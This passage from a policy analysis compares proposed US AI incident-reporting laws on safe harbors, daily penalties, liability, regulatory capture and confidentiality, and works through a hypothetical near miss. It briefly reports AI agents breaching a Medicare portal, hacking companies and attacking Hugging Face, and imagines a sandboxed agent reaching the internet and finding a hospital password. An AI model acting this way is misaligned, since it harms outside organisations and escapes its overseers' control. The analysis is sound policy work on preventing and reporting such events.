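Under the bill, developers would report within 72 hours to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. However, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, including summaries of risks from internal use, and could also sue for violations of the reporting rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would override new state rules on incident reporting but preserve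 generally applicable laws, which are the basis of California's case against OpenAI. An attorney general could therefore read a developer's confidential report and then sue under an older consumer law, because the reporting section doesn't prohibit using the report this way.

The bill's explicit exemption from federal public-records requests covers material from the independent assessments required of the largest developers. Incident reports have no such exemption, so a developer might have to rely on general ones, such as the one for trade secrets.

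The bill would make licensed assessors, which check developers' safety, immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The exception is death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill thus protects assessors much more than it protects developers that report their own failures. ARI opposes immunity for such assessors once the government relies mainly on their work, because immunity would protect them from the consequences of their negligence.

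The FRONTIER Act would make it easier for developers to predict when the government might block a release. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. A developer with a worrying but less extreme test result would therefore have less reason to fear that reporting it would keep its model off the market.

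#### The other proposals

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the government stop a model only if a federal judge ordered it and the risk was imminent and as large as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but Politico's account, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, mentions no protection for developers that do.

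An older proposal, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, included a 30-day right to cure, which normally lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation in time. This makes the law more forgiving but doesn't specifically reward reporting, because a company that waits until the government catches it gets the same 30 days.

The Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer's report could then help its case by showing that it fixed a problem promptly, or hurt it by showing that it ignored alarms. Without a restriction on how reports could be used, the duty would probably make developers'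 lawyers more cautious about disclosure.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines a bill with incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, under which states could set stricter rules. Several authorities receiving the same evidence would therefore remain a problem, unless the final bill also limited how states could use it.

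ARI's blueprint contains the most direct promise, that "no developer is ever penalized for a truthful disclosure alone". Under its plan, developers would file confidential reports on the automation of AI research every quarter and within four business days of a major change. The plan would also protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith.

The word "alone" greatly limits the promise. If a developer reports that no human reviews 70 percent of the changes its agents make to training code, the regulator can't fine it just for reporting that. But if the developer's safety framework promised human review of at least half of the changes, the regulator could use the same filing as evidence of a violation. ARI explicitly rejects immunity or a safe harbor for developers that comply with its rules.

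### Higher penalties for hiding incidents

Both House bills would penalize concealment much more heavily than the state laws do, because each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $2 million a day under the AI Incident Reporting Act. If the government discovered a hidden incident a year after the reporting deadline, the maximum would be $365 million or $730 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

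These sums could change a company's decision even if it expects lawsuits. Suppose that a company pays no fine if it reports, that the incident has a 10 percent chance of coming to light otherwise, and that victims will sue once they know. If the company stays silent, it pays the penalty and the claims only if somebody discovers the incident. Reporting is then cheaper as long as

private claims ≤ (0.1 × penalty) ÷ 0.9

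With SB 53's penalty of $1 million, reporting pays only if the claims are below about $111,000. A penalty of $365 million would raise that limit to about $41 million, and a penalty of $730 million would raise it to about $81 million. These figures assume that the authority imposes the maximum penalty and that a year passes before it finds out, so the real limits would probably be lower.

Daily penalties also give a company that has missed the reporting deadline a strong reason to stay silent and hope nobody finds out. After six months, it already owes up to $180 million under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could solve this by reducing the penalty for companies that report late but before anyone else discovers the incident.

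Late disclosure is a problem. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

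### Can a company buy immunity by confessing?

Critics of safe harbors worry that a company could run a reckless test, report the damage promptly and avoid any penalty. The Southwest Airlines case showed that this can happen when a regulator accepts a disclosure without checking that the company has fixed the problem.

The usual reply is to attach conditions to the protection, like those for airlines and polluters, and to refuse it to a developer that acted recklessly. For incidents that cause harm, the regulator can also still impose part of the fine, as Arlen and Kraakman recommended. These measures answer the objection well for actual harm, provided that somebody checks the conditions. Full relief is easier to defend for near misses because nobody has suffered a loss.

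In the United States, the government may also give up less than the objection implies. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. If prosecutors would rarely win such a case anyway, promising not to bring it doesn't weaken deterrence much. A new duty of care would change this by creating more liability to waive.

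Conditions on protection are risky for a developer because a word like "reckless" is open to dispute, and the developer may learn whether it qualifies only after handing over the evidence. A regulator could reduce that risk by deciding within a fixed period, such as 60 days, and giving reasons that later applicants can read.

### What happens to victims?

A safe harbor from private lawsuits would shift some of the cost of an accident to the people it harmed. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, offers a similar protection. It would shield developers from some suits if they published detailed documentation, including their models' known failures. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* explains that a developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update the documentation within 30 days of discovering a flaw. Doctors and lawyers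 who used the model would remain liable to their patients and clients.

This approach doesn't suit incidents like the Hugging Face breach. A patient harmed by a doctor's use of AI can still sue the doctor. But when an escaped agent hacks a company, no such professional is involved, so if the law protected the developer, the company would have nobody else to sue. In October, a House Democrat instead proposed a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

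A better compromise is to keep the report out of court but preserve the victim's claim, as Moran's bill does. The victim could still demand the logs. A reporting scheme can also help victims by requiring the developer to notify them. If Anthropic had not searched its records, for example, some of the organisations its models broke into might never have known they had a claim.

The compromise still gives developers a reason to stay silent, because notifying a victim makes a lawsuit more likely. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by letting victims recover their full losses, but no punitive damages, from a developer that warned them promptly. Victims would lose the chance of punitive damages, but they would be worse off if they never learned about the break-in.

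### Liability without a blanket safe harbor

In its June 2026 blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and shouldn't provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It asked for incident reports only on "deployed models". Six weeks later, OpenAI agents, some of them running on an unreleased prototype, attacked Hugging Face.

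Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan argues that audits and disclosures can detect a failure but don't bind a company unless the failure has consequences. Liability provides those consequences, and a blanket safe harbor would remove them. Developers would then have little to lose by meeting their other duties badly.

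However, Khan calls OpenAI's phrase "a stance rather than a standard" because it leaves open what a claimant would have to prove. Legislators would need to decide:

- what standard of care a developer has to meet, such as avoiding negligence or only recklessness;
- who may sue;
- whether compliance with the rules protects a developer completely or only counts as evidence that it took care.

Whether compliance is a complete defense or only evidence of care matters a lot for reporting. If it is a complete defense, a developer could file a report, meet the minimum standard and escape liability for an obviously dangerous test. If it is only evidence of care, a jury can consider everything else the developer knew, so the developer has a reason to do more than the minimum but can't be sure that a report will help it.

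Khan also questions OpenAI's focus on severe harms. Liability usually depends on how someone behaved, and a rule based only on the size of the harm could leave many significant losses without a remedy. It would also give developers little guidance on near misses, which cause no harm but may involve a lot of carelessness.

This argument is persuasive against blanket protection, but it doesn't rule out a narrow safe harbor. A law can waive the fine for a promptly reported near miss and still make the developer pay for damage it causes.

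### Captured regulators and secret reports

A regulator that depends on companies for information may hesitate to offend them. Khan points out that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which in AI is the developers. The government also has to hire people who have worked at frontier labs, because few others have the expertise. Khan recommends that the regulator consult the public and give reasons when it changes binding rules, and considers recusal rules and cooling-off periods essential.

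ARI would rotate government examiners and restrict their ability to take jobs at the companies they examine. Developers would pay for private assessments through a fund run by the regulator, and an assessor could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer. These measures should help, although there are so few frontier developers that examiners may have few other employers to choose from. A legal duty to report also reduces the regulator's dependence on developers, because a developer can't lawfully punish a strict regulator by withholding reports.

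Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect and can keep people from learning about dangers they face. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would give Congress and the president anonymized, aggregated information about incidents each year, starting by January 2028. That could be far too late for a hospital that wants to know whether AI agents are attacking networks like its own.

Secrecy also deprives officials of outside expertise. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, amateur critics and employees of rival developers publicly raised many of the most useful questions about it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to share information with the public and with vulnerable companies when it is safe. A regulator could publish what it learned within weeks and withhold the developer's name, trade secrets and any details that would help an attacker. It would have to name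 the developer when people need to know this to protect themselves.

### Reports filed in bulk

If every report brings protection, a developer has a reason to report everything. Its AI systems could draft thousands of reports in an afternoon. The regulator might then miss a serious event among them, and the developer could later say that it had reported the event.

Protection should therefore cover only events that the developer clearly identifies, ranks by severity and explains. GovAI's requirement for a repair plan would also help, because writing and carrying out 5,000 plans is expensive. Developers could report minor events in a separate statistical report that doesn't protect them from fines.

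Khan warns that a poorly defined threshold could produce a system that "collapses into noise or nothing". If the law penalizes developers for each day a report is overdue but doesn't clearly define "loss of control", they will probably report too much. A regulator could publish worked examples and update them as it learns which events are informative.

### A near miss under a complete scheme

No legislature has proposed all of these protections at once, but a hypothetical case shows how they could fit together. A developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. A fault in a supplier's test environment leaves the model's agents connected to the internet, and on Monday morning one of them finds a working password for a hospital's network. The developer's alarms don't go off, but an engineer reading the logs for another reason notices and stops the run before the agent uses the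 password.

1. **Monday.** The developer pauses similar tests and preserves its logs. It tells the hospital to change the password and tells the supplier about the fault.
2. **By Thursday morning.** It sends a one-page notice to a reporting center that has no power to fine anyone. The notice gives the date, what the agent did, how the run ended and what remains unknown.
3. **Within a week.** The center warns other developers that use the same test environment, without naming the one that reported.
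4. **Within 30 days.** The developer files a full account of the cause, the failed alarms and the planned repair. It also searches its records for earlier cases and reports what it finds.
5. **Within 60 days.** Because the alarms failed and the target was a hospital, an independent investigator reviews the event and tests the repair.
6. **Within 90 days.** The center publishes a summary.

The law would treat the possible consequences as follows:

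| Consequence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Fine for the faulty test setup | Waived once the investigator confirms the repair |
| Use of the report, or leads from it, in enforcement or lawsuits | Barred |
| Use of logs and other evidence obtained independently | Allowed |
| The hospital's costs | The developer pays |
| Order to stop dangerous tests | Always possible |
| Penalty for a late or knowingly false report | Never waived |
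| Penalty for reckless or repeated failures, and prosecution for deliberate crimes | Never waived |

The public summary would describe the faulty setup, the failed alarms and the repair, and identify the target as a healthcare provider. It would omit the names of the developer and the hospital, and how the agent found the password. The developer could publish its own account with the same protection as the original report.

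If the agent instead uses the password and copies 200 patients' records, the regulator still imposes part of the fine, the patients can claim damages, and the center names the developer. If the same fault puts agents online again three months later, the developer loses the waiver for the second event because it broke its promise to fix the fault.

A scheme like this needs an enforcement body as well as the reporting center, since the center can't punish a developer that sends nothing. The enforcement body would inspect developers and bring cases using evidence from sources other than the center. The center would tell the enforcement body only whether a developer had met the deadlines and completed the repair.

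Congress could make these rules binding on federal agencies and the states, but not on the European Commission. If the developer sells its models in Europe, the Commission could ask for the same facts and use them in its own case. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. Such an agreement would also have to restrict how each side uses the reports, or a developer protected in the United States could still have its reports used against it in Europe.
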